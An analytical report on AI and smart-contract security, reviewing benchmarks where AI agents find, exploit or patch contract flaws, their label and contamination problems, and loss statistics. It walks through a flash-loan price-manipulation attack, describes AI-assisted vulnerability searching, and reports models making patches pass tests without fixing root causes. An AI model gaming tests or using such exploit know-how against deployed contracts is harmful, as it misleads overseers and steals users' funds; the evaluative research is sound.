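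The second test is a common way to check a contract on its own. Developers replace outside services with stand-ins so that the results don't depend on the day's prices, but a stand-in that supplies the correct price hides the mistake. The third is an integration test, which runs the new code with the systems it depends on. Developers can run one on a copy of the blockchain before a proposal goes to a vote. The 10% margin is arbitrary, and a far looser one would have caught the error, since the price was wrong by a factor of nearly 2,000.

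Moonwell is therefore a reason to run functional and integration tests, whereas The DAO was a reason to run exploit tests. A developer could think to compare a price with the market without knowing about past attacks. Ohtamaa pointed out that Claude can write such tests. As with access checks, though, someone other than the model should supply the expected result.

### Later losses

Published reports don't appear to trace any later loss to AI-written contract code, but this is weak evidence that such code has become safe. Outsiders could see the link at Moonwell because the project's code was public and its commits carried an AI co-author line, which developers can leave out. They could not have seen such a line for an unpublished contract like Truebit's.

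Several later incidents involved AI in other ways. In July 2026 Secret Network, a blockchain project, lost $4.7 million from a bridge, a system for moving assets between blockchains. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Forces Secret Network Migration to Arbitrum* (2026) reports that the attackers used AI tools to exploit weaknesses in old code, but does not suggest that AI had written that code. The Block's *Moonwell investigates lending market issue on Base* (2026) describes advances in AI as an apparent cause of the year's wave of thefts, but it does not blame AI-written contracts either.

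A keyword search for AI-related exploits could also wrongly include Moonwell's August loss. The attacker only manipulated the price of MAMO, the token of an AI-powered personal finance app. The app's developers said nobody had compromised its contracts.

Landymore's (2026) account of the theft of nearly $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, doesn't involve a flaw in a smart contract, whether written by a person or a model, although the headline blames vibe coding. In June an employee trying to install an AI coding tool clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software. Binance replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned who worked on its wallet team. They then invited another engineer to a fake job interview and sent an "assignment" containing malicious code, which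 gave them control of that engineer's machine. They also hijacked an AI tool during the attack.

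## Past exploits and audit findings as tests of AI: SCONE-bench and EVMbench

Moonwell's loss was a single event, but benchmarks built from past failures can be repeated with different models. Two of them, SCONE-bench and EVMbench, give an AI agent code with a known flaw and score whether the agent finds, exploits or fixes it.

Scores have risen fast. In May 2026, one model exploited all 12 contracts in an updated version of SCONE-bench. But both benchmarks measure what a model can do with flaws in other people's code, not how safe its own code is. Critics have also found wrong labels in EVMbench and argued that models may have seen its answers in training.

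### SCONE-bench's exploited contracts

Xiao, Killian and colleagues introduced SCONE-bench in December 2025, in a project with the AI company Anthropic. It contains 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The researchers took them from DeFiHackLabs, the public collection of reconstructed attacks, and left out thefts that relied on stolen keys or deceiving people.

For each task, the agent gets the contract's source code and a private copy of the blockchain from a chosen moment. It has 60 minutes to write a program that takes money from the contract, and it passes if it gains at least 0.1 ether, or 0.1 of the equivalent currency on another network. As with BAXBENCH's exploits, a pass demonstrates a real vulnerability.

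Ten models had eight attempts at each contract, and together they solved 207 of the 405 contracts (51%). Counting the best of eight attempts is reasonable, since real attackers can also keep trying. The 207 combines the successes of all ten models, so no single model necessarily solved that many.

DeFiHackLabs publishes a working reconstruction of each attack, so a model's training data could include the answers. The researchers therefore looked separately at 34 contracts that attackers exploited after March 2025, the latest date covered by most of the models' training data. (For Claude Opus 4.5 they used June.) Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together solved 19 of the 34, or 56%.

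The models did slightly better on the later contracts, whereas they would be expected to do worse if they had mostly been recalling published answers. This is some evidence against memorisation as the main explanation, but a sample of 34 has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way, and the later contracts may have been easier.

Xiao and colleagues prefer to score models by the simulated money they take, because attackers care about money. This is reasonable for estimating the threat from AI but not for judging code. Two of the 19 contracts accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million that the models took. The researchers also found that the proceeds depended mainly on how much money a contract held and hardly at all on how complicated its code was.

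Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) published the benchmark's newest results in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. They used 12 exploits reported after 1 January 2026, later than the training data of any model they tested. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12, taking $35 million in simulation, while the next-best model took about $20 million. Anthropic was testing its own models, but the balance check leaves little room for generous marking. The small sample is a bigger concern, since a model that can exploit 80% of such contracts would still exploit all 12 about 7% of the time.

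Truebit was among the harder contracts, and only Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 could exploit it. Even a familiar type of flaw like overflow can evidently be hard to find and exploit, although part of the difficulty may be that Truebit's source code is unpublished.

### A scan for unknown flaws

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that even contracts exploited after a model's training might not be completely new to it, so they ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. They selected these from more than nine million contracts on one network, keeping only traded tokens with published source code and at least $1,000 available for trading.

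Both agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulation. GPT-5's scan cost $3,476, so the notional profit was $218.

Both flaws resembled missing access checks. In one contract, the developers forgot to mark a public calculator function as read-only, so anyone could change the contract's records by calling it. In the other, anyone could claim certain fees if the person entitled to them had never named a recipient.

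The agents found two flaws in the 2,849 contracts, but nobody knows how many they missed. Scanning new code avoids contamination, but without a full list of the flaws in that code, there is no way to calculate a success rate. The scan also didn't separate AI-written contracts from human-written ones, so it can't show how the two compare.

### EVMbench's three scores

OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench in February 2026. The code flaws in EVMbench come from audits rather than thefts, so many may never have cost anyone money. Most are from contests on Code4rena, a platform where independent auditors compete to find flaws in a project's code. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) says some come from the security auditing of Tempo, a blockchain designed for payments.

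The figures below are those at release and come from *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security*, an article by the security company Cantina.

| Mode | What the agent has to do | Flaws | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Report the flaws in a project's code | 120 | 45.6% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Patch | Remove a flaw and keep the code working | 45 | 41.5% | GPT-5.3-Codex |
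| Exploit | Take the funds on a private test blockchain | 24 | 72.2% | GPT-5.3-Codex |

The highest score, GPT-5.3-Codex's 72% in exploit mode, comes from the smallest set, which has only 24 vulnerabilities. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* describes a dataset of 120 vulnerabilities and then reports that the model exploited 72% "of the vulnerabilities", so a reader would naturally assume the score covers all 120.

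OpenAI's page now lists 117 flaws and an exploit score of 71.0%, without explaining the change. Either score is far above the 33.3% of GPT-5, which came out about six months earlier. Yukseloglu (2026), writing for Paradigm in *EVMbench*, recalls that the best models exploited less than 20% of the most serious Code4rena flaws when work on the benchmark began.

In detect mode, a language model compares the agent's report with the human auditors' findings and counts the matches. It doesn't deduct points for false alarms, so an agent can raise its score by reporting every suspicion. OpenAI says it has no reliable way to tell whether an extra finding is a mistake or a real flaw that the auditors missed. Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026) points out that nobody can calculate a false alarm rate from EVMbench, because the benchmark includes only some of each audit's findings.

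Nethermind's own tool, AuditAgent, shows how this can penalise useful behaviour. It found 74% of the flaws before a filter removed its doubtful findings and 67% afterwards. An auditor would probably prefer the filtered report, which scores lower. (Both figures are well above the 47% that Nethermind gives for Claude Opus 4.6 alone, but the company sells the tool.)

AI auditors still often raise false alarms, according to *Measuring Where Intent Gets Lost in Agentic Smart Contract Synthesis* (2026). In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used EVMbench to test 83 sets of reusable auditing instructions for AI agents.

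### Repairing a contract and writing one

A model can do well at detection and still write unsafe code. Vechev's coding agents identified about 70% of the vulnerabilities they had introduced themselves. A model that is poor at detection could also write safe contracts by keeping to simple, standard designs. Exploit scores are even weaker evidence of whether a model writes safe code, because they depend on persistence and skill at assembling transactions, which don't help with writing access checks.

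Patching is the closest of the three to writing safe code, because the result has to be secure and still work. OpenAI grades a patch by running the project's own tests, which must pass, and an exploit, which must fail. SusVibes scores new features in Python projects in a similar way.

CyberChainBench counts a contract as repaired only if the original attack fails and legitimate transactions still succeed. Huang and colleagues built the benchmark from 541 incidents in DeFiHackLabs, of which 94 were suitable for patching. They install each patched contract on a copy of the blockchain and replay the original attack, then legitimate transactions from the contract's history. The best agent repaired only 23.4% of contracts.

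| Agent and model | Patch stopped the attack | Patch also kept legitimate use working |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 47.9% | 23.4% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 21.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 54.3% | 19.1% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.4% | 18.1% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9% | 1.1% |

Gemini stopped 93 of the 94 attacks but preserved normal use in only one case. A patch that made the function reject every call would have the same effect. Judged on security alone, Gemini would be far ahead of the other four, and it is actually the worst of them. Among the others, the models that stopped more attacks also tended to break more contracts. (One of the paper's tables gives GPT-5.2 a patching score of 24.5%, which would be the highest of all, but another gives it 17.5%.)

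These results also conflict with EVMbench's conclusion that the main obstacle for AI is finding flaws, not fixing them. GPT-5.2 did reach 90.2% in EVMbench's patch mode when told which mechanism was broken. Huang and colleagues told their agents more, including the type of flaw, the function it was in and the transactions that had exploited it, but the best newer model still failed more than three-quarters of the time.

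Differences between the tests probably explain much of this. A CyberChainBench patch must work with data the old contract stored and handle transactions that real users sent. EVMbench relies on the project's tests, which may check less. CyberChainBench is more realistic for somebody repairing a contract in use.

Even a patch that passes both checks may be too narrow. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious vulnerabilities in other kinds of software. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable paths, or added a check that made the tests pass without fixing the underlying cause. Six vulnerabilities is a small sample, but Pogorelec (2026) likewise reports in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* that AI patches can stop a crash without fixing the bug, and that benchmark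 scores often don't reflect the difference. A patching score based on one replayed attack may therefore be too high.

### Four flaws that weren't there

In a March 2026 review of EVMbench, OpenZeppelin (2026) examined only audits dated after August 2025, which models were least likely to have seen in training. It concluded that at least four findings labelled "high severity" were not exploitable.

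Two of the four labels do not account for the compiler's arithmetic check. One finding described a subtraction that would wrap around and let someone drain deposits, but the contract used Solidity 0.8.20 or later, so the subtraction would revert. Another described reentrancy in a function that pays out a member's share of a pool, but the same check reverts the whole transaction if the repeated calls add up to more than the member owns.

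The other two findings were wrong because the contracts themselves had safeguards against the reported attacks. The first attack was to reuse a signed payment message on a different network, but the signature covered the network's identity. The second was for a trader to cancel an order twice and get two refunds, but the first cancellation erased the detail that the second one needed.

OpenZeppelin sells audits and was preparing its own AI security service, so it had a commercial reason to question a rival standard. But its objections are specific, and anyone who reads Solidity can check them against the code.

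Four wrong labels out of 120 can shift a detection score by up to 3.3 percentage points, which matters when agents have similar scores. The wrong labels also give an agent that repeats the false finding an advantage over one that correctly considers the contracts safe. Such labels are less likely to remain in exploit mode, where the benchmark's makers can run their own solution to confirm that a task is possible.

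OpenZeppelin partly blames the poor quality of public data and warns against relying on contest findings alone. But all four findings it rejects came from the Tempo audits, not from Code4rena contests. OpenZeppelin checked only part of the dataset, so its review doesn't show whether the contest findings, which make up most of the benchmark, are any better.

OpenAI and Paradigm don't appear to have replied publicly. The drop from 120 flaws to 117 might be a response, but a difference of three doesn't match OpenZeppelin's four, and OpenAI gives no reason for the change.

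### Nought out of 110, then twelve out of twelve

OpenZeppelin also complained about contamination. EVMbench's agents had no web access during the test, but most of the audit reports had been public for months or years. The benchmark's files include a marker so that developers can filter them out of future models' training data, but this doesn't help with reports that models were already trained on.

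Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) tested this concern in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* with 22 real attacks from after mid-February 2026, by which time developers had released all the models in the study. They also reran EVMbench with 26 combinations of model, settings and agent software, up from the original 14.

The best agent in the rerun detected 47.5% of EVMbench's flaws, close to the original 45.6%. Exploit scores changed more. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 72.2% in the original test to a best of 49.7% in the rerun, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 61.1%. Luck could account for part of the gap, because each of the 24 flaws is worth about four percentage points and most agents had only one try. In five of six comparisons, the same model detected more flaws with open-source agent software than with its developer's own.

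If memorisation had inflated the EVMbench scores, agents should have detected fewer flaws in the new attacks. Most detected more.

| Agent | Detected in EVMbench | Detected in the 22 new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.5% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, high effort | 22.5% | 59.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.2% | 55.0% |
| GLM-5 | 20.8% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools | 37.5% | 30.0% |

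This result, which the paper discusses only briefly, weakens the case that contamination explains EVMbench's detection scores. The comparison is imperfect because each new attack involved exactly one flaw, and that flaw was serious enough for someone to have exploited it. Memorisation could explain Gemini's drop, but with 20 attacks, so could chance. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of memorisation.

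The exploit result attracted more attention. Five agents tried all 22 attacks, and none of the 110 attempts made a profit. The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'* (2026) took its headline from Zhou, a co-founder of the security company BlockSec, and repeated Zhou's summary, "Exploit success: 0%."

That figure is hard to reconcile with SCONE-bench, where Opus 4.5, an older model than any of the five, exploited 13 of 20 contracts from after June 2025. Those tests also used copies of the real blockchain and required the agent to make money. Peng, Wu and Zhou's agents had six hours, compared with one in SCONE-bench, so the time limit doesn't explain the difference. But SCONE-bench's agents had eight attempts each, started with a million units of the network's currency and had a tool for finding the best way to exchange tokens. Agents in the re-evaluation had to obtain the tokens they needed,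 and many never settled on a strategy. The zero therefore probably reflects the re-evaluation's set-up as much as the models.

The zero result is also out of date. Two months later, Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview scored 12 out of 12. The attacks and conditions were different, so this doesn't refute the earlier test, but it means the zero is no longer evidence that current models can't exploit new contracts.

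The findings on which flaws agents detect have held up better. Peng, Wu and Zhou found that agents reliably caught missing access checks, simple reentrancy and arithmetic overflow. Of the 22 new attacks, six were detected by all or nearly all of the agents and four by none. One of the six involved an unchecked multiplication like BeautyChain's. The agents did badly on subtle rounding errors and on flaws spread across several contracts, the kinds of mistake behind the losses at Balancer and GMX. By early 2026, then, the classic mistakes were among the easiest for a model to recognise in someone else's code.

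### Tests built from famous exploits

Testing AI-written code against The DAO, Parity and BeautyChain raises the same problems, mostly in a worse form. EVMbench's critics suspected but could not confirm that its audit reports were in the models' training data. The training data of any model trained on public text almost certainly includes descriptions of The DAO exploit and its fix.

Contamination has a slightly different effect when the model is writing code. If a model adds the missing check because the BeautyChain theft was in its training data, the function is still safer. But as with the simple reentrancy test, a pass is weak evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar case.

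Names in the code can also reveal the answer. According to *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development* (2026), clues in the wording of code can inflate detection scores, and a model may fail on unfamiliar code without descriptive names. Function names like batchTransfer and initWallet are clues for anyone who knows the past exploits. If a model handles the original code correctly but fails on the same logic with different names, it probably recognised the incident without working out the flaw.

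Using only recent exploits reduces the risk of contamination but leaves very few cases. This restriction cut SCONE-bench from 405 contracts to 34, and then to 12 for 2026 models. Each new model's training data probably includes the previous test set, so the number of usable cases depends on how many contracts have been exploited since that model's training ended.

Labels need checking even for confirmed thefts. Huang and colleagues reviewed the AI-generated labels for their 541 incidents by hand and corrected 141 inconsistencies in the type of flaw or the function responsible. Some were mistakes, but others reflected an unclear boundary between price manipulation and accounting errors. Labels should also include the compiler version, since two of the findings that OpenZeppelin rejected were made without considering it.

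Benchmarks built from past exploits also leave out safe code. Every contract in SCONE-bench has a flaw, so an agent that assumes every contract is flawed is always right. Most code that an auditor sees has no such flaw, so a test of AI-written contracts would need to include sound ones to show whether it can distinguish them from flawed ones.

The famous exploit classes are not typical of recent thefts either. In CyberChainBench, which covers 2020 to 2026, reentrancy accounts for 9% of incidents and access control for 18%. Accounting errors and price manipulation make up 55%, although these categories probably include some overflows and rounding mistakes.

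## Vulnerable but not exploited: what attackers take from deployed contracts

Analysis tools flag many contracts that nobody attacks, and they miss most of the flaws that attackers use. By mid-2020, attackers had exploited at most about 2% of the 23,327 Ethereum contracts that researchers' tools had flagged. When another team ran five tools on contracts from 127 real attacks, the tools caught the flaw in only 11. The number of Slither findings in AI-written code is therefore a poor guide to how much money that code would lose.

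### Two in a hundred

*Smart Contract Vulnerabilities*, by Perez and Livshits, collects results from six earlier research projects, whose tools had examined 821,219 contracts. The tools' results often differed. Of the 774 contracts that Oyente and Securify had both examined and at least one had flagged for reentrancy, both tools flagged only 185.

Every past transaction is on the blockchain, so Perez and Livshits could look for attacks directly. They replayed about 20 million transactions involving the flagged contracts, recorded each instruction that ran, and searched the records with a rule for each of six kinds of flaw. The reentrancy rule matched any contract that called another and received a call back before the first call had finished. The overflow rule compared the result of each calculation with the exact answer. The rule for missing access checks matched any sensitive step, such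 as self-destruction, that ran without an earlier check on the caller. They tested the rules on The DAO and Parity's library and detected both attacks.

| Flaw | Contracts flagged | Possibly exploited | Share | Ether taken, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reentrancy | 4,337 | 116 | 2.7% | 6,076 |
| Missing access checks | 5,163 | 42 | 0.8% | 0 |
| Integer overflow | 2,492 | 62 | 2.5% | 1,842 |
| All six kinds | 23,327 | 463 | 2.0% | 8,487 |

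The flagged contracts held 3.12 million ether when the six projects published their results, worth about $600 million at the 2020 price. Attackers took at most 8,487 ether, or 0.27% of the total. That figure is too high because it includes 5,885 ether from one contract on the Maker platform, which Maker's own developers had attacked to confirm a flaw. Without that test, the share falls below 0.1%.

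The result depends heavily on which contracts were in the sample, which did not include The DAO or the Parity wallets. The DAO's attacker took 3.64 million ether, more than all the flagged contracts held and about 430 times what attackers took from them. The total also leaves out stolen tokens, so it would not count a theft like BeautyChain's. Some of the contracts that nobody had attacked by 2020 may have lost money since. Truebit's flaw was on the blockchain for about five years before anyone exploited it.

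### Empty contracts and guarded ones

Perez and Livshits's main explanation is that most of the contracts had nothing worth stealing. Only about 2,000 of the 23,327 held any ether, and most of those held less than one. Ten contracts held about 95% of the total. Balances were also rare across Ethereum as a whole, where only 3% of the 15 million contracts had one.

Perez and Livshits inspected the six richest flagged contracts, which held 83% of the ether still in the sample. Five seemed secure, and the researchers could find no information about the sixth. The richest was the Ethereum Foundation's multi-signature wallet, with 649,493 ether. Oyente had flagged it for reentrancy, but only the wallet's owners could call its functions, so an attacker would have had to be an owner.

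A few contracts had no protection against theft and still lost nothing. Perez and Livshits found 48 identical contracts that had held up to 4,867 ether between them, which anyone could have taken with a single transaction. But the ether usually left the contracts within a minute, so a thief would have needed software already monitoring them.

Later work has examined whether the contracts that nobody attacked could have been exploited. *Why smart contracts reported as vulnerable were not exploited* ran seven detectors on 136,969 contracts. The detectors reported 4,364 as vulnerable, but 75% of those were unexploitable.

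Even collections of known vulnerabilities contain many that attackers can't exploit. *Do Automated Fixes Truly Mitigate Smart Contract Exploits?* (2025) tried to exploit all 143 contracts in SmartBugs, one of the collections that Do and colleagues used for their prompts, and succeeded with 91. In 30 of the other 52, the flaw was behind an owner-only check or did no harm. Nine had no public function through which an attacker could reach the flaw. Seven were labelled with the wrong compiler version and did not have the flaw under the right one.

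For AI-written code, the share of findings that are exploitable is a more useful number than the 2% exploitation rate. That rate depends on how much money real contracts held, and contracts written for a study hold none, so it can't be applied to the 47% of GPT-4.1's contracts that Slither flagged to estimate how many attackers would exploit. The study of 4,364 contracts suggests that about a quarter of findings are exploitable, but its tools and mix of contracts were different, so that is a rough guide at best.

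### Attacks that the tools missed

The opposite error is harder to see, because a tool that misses a flaw produces no warning to check. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts* (2023), looked for it in 516 serious bugs from 2021 and 2022. Most came from Code4rena's audit contests and 54 from reports on deployed contracts. After setting aside those that an outside user couldn't exploit through the contract itself, the researchers had 341 contest bugs and 44 from deployed contracts. (They call the 44 "real-world exploits", but 16 were flaws that friendly hackers reported for a reward.)

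They then asked whether any of 37 published tools and methods could detect each type of bug. In both groups, 79.5% were undetectable by any of them. This estimate favors the tools, because the researchers assumed that each one worked perfectly on every type it covered. But developers had probably already used some of these tools and fixed what they found, which would leave mostly the bugs that tools miss. So 79.5% is a fair description of what gets past the tools, but it doesn't show that they are useless.

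In *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools* (2023), Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues ran five tools, including Slither and Mythril, on the contracts from 127 attacks that had cost $2.3 billion. They left out thefts that didn't involve a flaw in the contracts or in how those contracts worked together. The table shows the results for the three classes and for the two most common causes; an attack can have more than one cause.

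| Flaw | Attacks | Attacks the tools caught | Other findings of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reentrancy | 13 | 11 | 71 |
| Wrong function visibility | 8 | 0 | 62 |
| Other access control | 5 | 0 | 19 |
| Integer overflow | 0 | 0 | 69 |
| Missing logic or sanity check | 42 | No tool covered it | None |
| Price oracle manipulation | 29 | No tool covered it | None |

Slither caught all 11 of the reentrancy attacks, and only one other tool caught any. Slither's reentrancy warnings are noisy, but a contract with a serious reentrancy flaw will probably get one. The tools caught none of the 13 attacks in the two access-control rows, where the missing checks in Parity's wallet would have belonged.

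The overflow row is the strangest, with 69 findings and no attacks. Chaliasos and colleagues didn't check these findings by hand, but reasoned that most must be false or unexploitable, since the contracts held millions of dollars and attackers had a strong incentive to try. That argument is plausible but not conclusive, because Truebit's contract was vulnerable for a long time before anyone exploited it.

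The 11 attacks accounted for $149 million, about 6% of the losses. Chaliasos and colleagues estimate that tools that check contracts against human-written rules might have prevented another 47 attacks, including those caused by missing logic. They didn't test this estimate, which depends on somebody having thought of the right rule.

### A theft from two working contracts

Price oracle manipulation caused 12 of the 35 exploits that the 37 tools in Zhang and colleagues' study couldn't detect, more than any other cause. It was the least common category in the audit contests, at 16 of 271. Only one auditor found the bug in three-quarters of those cases, so human reviewers evidently have trouble finding it too.

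Zhang and colleagues explain it with a simplified version of a $3.1 million theft from Deus Finance, a lending platform. The platform took its price for ether from a trading pool, a contract that holds two currencies and lets anyone swap one for the other. After each trade, the amounts in the pool must satisfy

$$x \times y = k$$

where *x* is the ether in the pool, *y* the dollars and *k* a constant. The price of one ether is *y* ÷ *x*. Suppose the pool holds 100 ether and $400,000, so ether costs $4,000. A borrower called Bob has deposited 100 ether with the lender, worth $400,000, and borrowed $100,000. The lender allows liquidation once a debt exceeds 80% of the deposit's value, which Bob's is nowhere near doing at this price. Alice, the attacker, then takes three steps in one transaction.

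| Step | Pool holds | Price of ether |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 ether, $400,000 | $4,000 |
| Alice sells the pool 100 ether for $200,000 | 200 ether, $200,000 | $1,000 |
| Alice repays Bob's $100,000 and takes his 100 ether | 200 ether, $200,000 | $1,000 |
| Alice buys 100 ether back from the pool for $200,000 | 100 ether, $400,000 | $4,000 |

At the false price, Bob's deposit seems to be worth only $100,000, and 80% of that is less than his debt. Alice pays $100,000 for ether worth $400,000 and makes $300,000, ignoring fees. She needs 100 ether and $100,000 to start, but she can borrow both with a flash loan. Nobody can correct the price between her trades, because the network runs the whole transaction before starting the next.

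The lender's flaw was using a pool price that a large trade could move. The pool worked as designed, the lender's arithmetic and access rules were correct, and a functional test with an unmanipulated price would pass. The pool's developers supplied a safer function that averages the price over a period, so a false price that lasts for one transaction has no effect. According to Zhang and colleagues, programmers often avoid this function because it uses more gas. A model asked for a low-gas lending contract could easily make the same choice.

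An exploit test for this flaw would need the pool, the lender and an attacker with borrowed money. Most of the studies of AI-written Solidity tested or scanned one function, file or contract at a time, so they could hardly have detected it.

### Losses by cause

In *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, Beyer (2026) sorted 218 attacks between January 2022 and March 2026 from Rekt's archive by cause. The attacks cost $7.76 billion. Beyer, who works for an audit firm, also classified 23,818 findings from public audit reports. The table compares the attacks with the audit findings for the causes most relevant here.

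| Cause | Attacks | Losses | Share of losses | Share of audit findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen private keys | 45 | $1,894 million | 24.4% | Negligible |
| Phishing and other deception | 12 | $1,511 million | 19.5% | Negligible |
| Access control | 30 | $994 million | 12.8% | 9.8% |
| Price manipulation | 43 | $666 million | 8.6% | 4.3% |
| Arithmetic | 7 | $288 million | 3.7% | 5.4% |
| Reentrancy | 14 | $256 million | 3.3% | 2.1% |

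Access control has by far the largest losses of the three classes, but most of that total probably comes from stolen keys rather than missing checks. In March 2022, thieves took $624 million from the Ronin bridge after gaining control of five of its nine validators' keys. Beyer describes this as a theft of keys, but it can't be in the stolen-key row, because keys, phishing, supply-chain attacks and governance attacks together account for only $502 million of the losses in 2022. Of the remaining causes, only access control and price manipulation have totals large enough to include Ronin, and Ronin had nothing to do with prices. If Ronin is counted under access control, the other 29 attacks in that category took $370 million, less than 5% of all losses.

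The arithmetic total is also misleading about Solidity, because it includes a $223 million overflow at Cetus, a trading platform on Sui, where contracts are written in a different language. The other six attacks took $65 million in total. Balancer's rounding loss was larger than that, so it must be listed under another cause if it is in the data at all.

Reentrancy, access control and arithmetic account for 20% of the losses, or about 9% without Ronin and Cetus. Some reentrancy losses were still large. In 2022, attackers used reentrancy to take $80 million from FEI/Rari, an audited project. Beyer writes that nine of the twelve largest attacks on audited projects had causes outside the normal scope of an audit, but the list supports only eight, because an audit should find reentrancy.

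OWASP's 2026 ranking puts access control first, but it doesn't establish how much money was lost to missing checks. According to the security company Zealynx, the ranking draws on 122 incidents from 2025 with about $905 million in contract losses, but no totals for each class seem to be public. *CredShields Leads OWASP Smart Contract Top 10 2026* (2026), a press release in CPO Magazine, acknowledges that operational failures, such as compromised multi-signature wallets, caused significant losses that year.

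The $905 million is about a quarter of what thieves took in 2025. Garcia (2025), in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again*, reports an estimate of more than $3.4 billion by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, and says about 59% of it went to North Korea. Most of the difference came from a single theft of more than $1.4 billion, in which attackers tricked the people who approved transfers at the exchange Bybit.

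Stolen keys and other failures outside the contracts also caused most of the losses in the first half of 2026. *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović, 2026) lists 135 incidents from that period, with losses of $940 million. Two incidents accounted for 61% of those losses. Kelp DAO lost $292 million after attackers compromised systems outside the blockchain and forged a message to its bridge, and Drift Protocol lost $285 million after attackers gained the authority held by its multi-signature wallet.

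*Crypto Hacks Nearly Triple in 2026 as AI Accelerates Flaws* (2026), an AI-generated news article from Basis Desk, reports much larger losses of $8.84 billion from January to November, including $7.3 billion from infrastructure and private keys. It attributes these figures to Immunefi, which runs reward programmes for reporting bugs. If Immunefi counted the theft of nearly $6.3 billion from Binance that Landymore reported, that theft would account for most of the increase. Whatever the exact total, most of the money lost in 2026 would have been lost even if no contract had contained any of the three classic flaws.

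### Equal samples and unequal targets

A benchmark normally gives every sample the same weight, but a contract is worth more to attackers when it holds more money. Suppose one model writes 100 contracts, and five of them have an exploitable flaw and hold $1,000 each. Another model writes 100 contracts, and only one has an exploitable flaw, but it holds $10 million. The second model has the better security score, at 99% against 95%, but its potential loss is 2,000 times as large.

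Real losses are about this lopsided. In Beyer's data, the eight largest attacks account for just over half of the money, and the 198 smallest for less than 29%. Equal weighting is therefore a poor way to predict losses, but it is still reasonable for comparing how well models write code, since the model doesn't determine how much money people later put into a contract.

An attacker also needs only one success. If a project deploys 20 contracts and each has an independent 5% chance of an exploitable flaw, the chance that at least one is exploitable is

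$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

even though a benchmark would score the model at 95%. In practice, flaws in code from one model may not be independent. If the model tends to repeat the same mistake, fewer projects might have a flaw, but an attacker who found it could reuse the exploit on all of those that did. Copies of BeautyChain's batchTransfer spread the same flaw to more than a dozen tokens without any help from AI.

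Attackers can also get in through things other than the contract. Gattermayer and colleagues found public audits from before the attack for 68 of their 135 incidents. In 46 of these, the attackers got in through something no audit had covered, such as a signing key, a website script or a later version of the code. In 20, the flaw was in code that auditors had reviewed. These figures suggest that a security score for generated contracts, like an audit, applies only to the code that somebody tested. They can't show how well audits work, because the dataset includes only projects that were attacked.

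### Small and forgotten contracts

The low exploitation rate that Perez and Livshits found depended partly on the cost of looking. A thief who spends days studying each contract won't bother with one that holds half an ether. If software does the searching, a contract is worth examining when

$$p \times V > c$$

where *p* is the chance of finding a working exploit, *V* is what it would take and *c* is the cost of the search. In the SCONE-bench scan of 2,849 contracts, GPT-5 cost about $1.22 per contract and found two flaws, so it broke even at roughly $1,700 per flaw. If the cost fell by a factor of ten, $170 would be enough. Automated searching would also threaten contracts like the 48 that held ether for only a minute at a time.

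Chainalysis argues that something like this is already happening to contracts whose developers never published the source code. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors* summarises its report, which identifies attacks on five such projects. The largest attack was on Truebit. The other projects included Trusted Volumes, which lost $5.9 million through an access control flaw; Aperture, which lost $3.2 million; and Ekubo, which lost $1.4 million. Attackers can decompile the bytecode into something readable, and Chainalysis says language models can then search the result for arithmetic errors, missing access checks and similar flaws much faster than people can.

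The best evidence of a systematic search comes from the attack on Truebit. BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says* reports that the attacker's address had taken 5 ether, then worth about $15,000, from a small project called Sparkle twelve days earlier. Chainalysis concludes that the attacker was "methodically searching for vulnerabilities" and moving from small targets to large ones.

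Two thefts suggest a search, but a patient person with a decompiler could have done it without AI. Ekubo is also a doubtful example of unpublished code, because Gattermayer and colleagues matched the code behind its loss to a version that auditors had reviewed on Code4rena. The attacker may not have needed to decompile anything.

The incident counts also don't clearly show a surge of small attacks. Half of the losses in Gattermayer and colleagues' data were below $413,000 and a quarter were below about $135,000, so attackers do take modest sums. But the data covers only six months, and there are no earlier figures collected in the same way to show whether small thefts have become more common. Beyer's data covers several years and contains 15 attacks for the first three months of 2026, about the same rate as the 59 in 2025. This is only weak evidence against a surge, because Rekt mostly reports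 larger thefts and the data stops in March, before the rise in incidents that Gattermayer and colleagues recorded in April and May.

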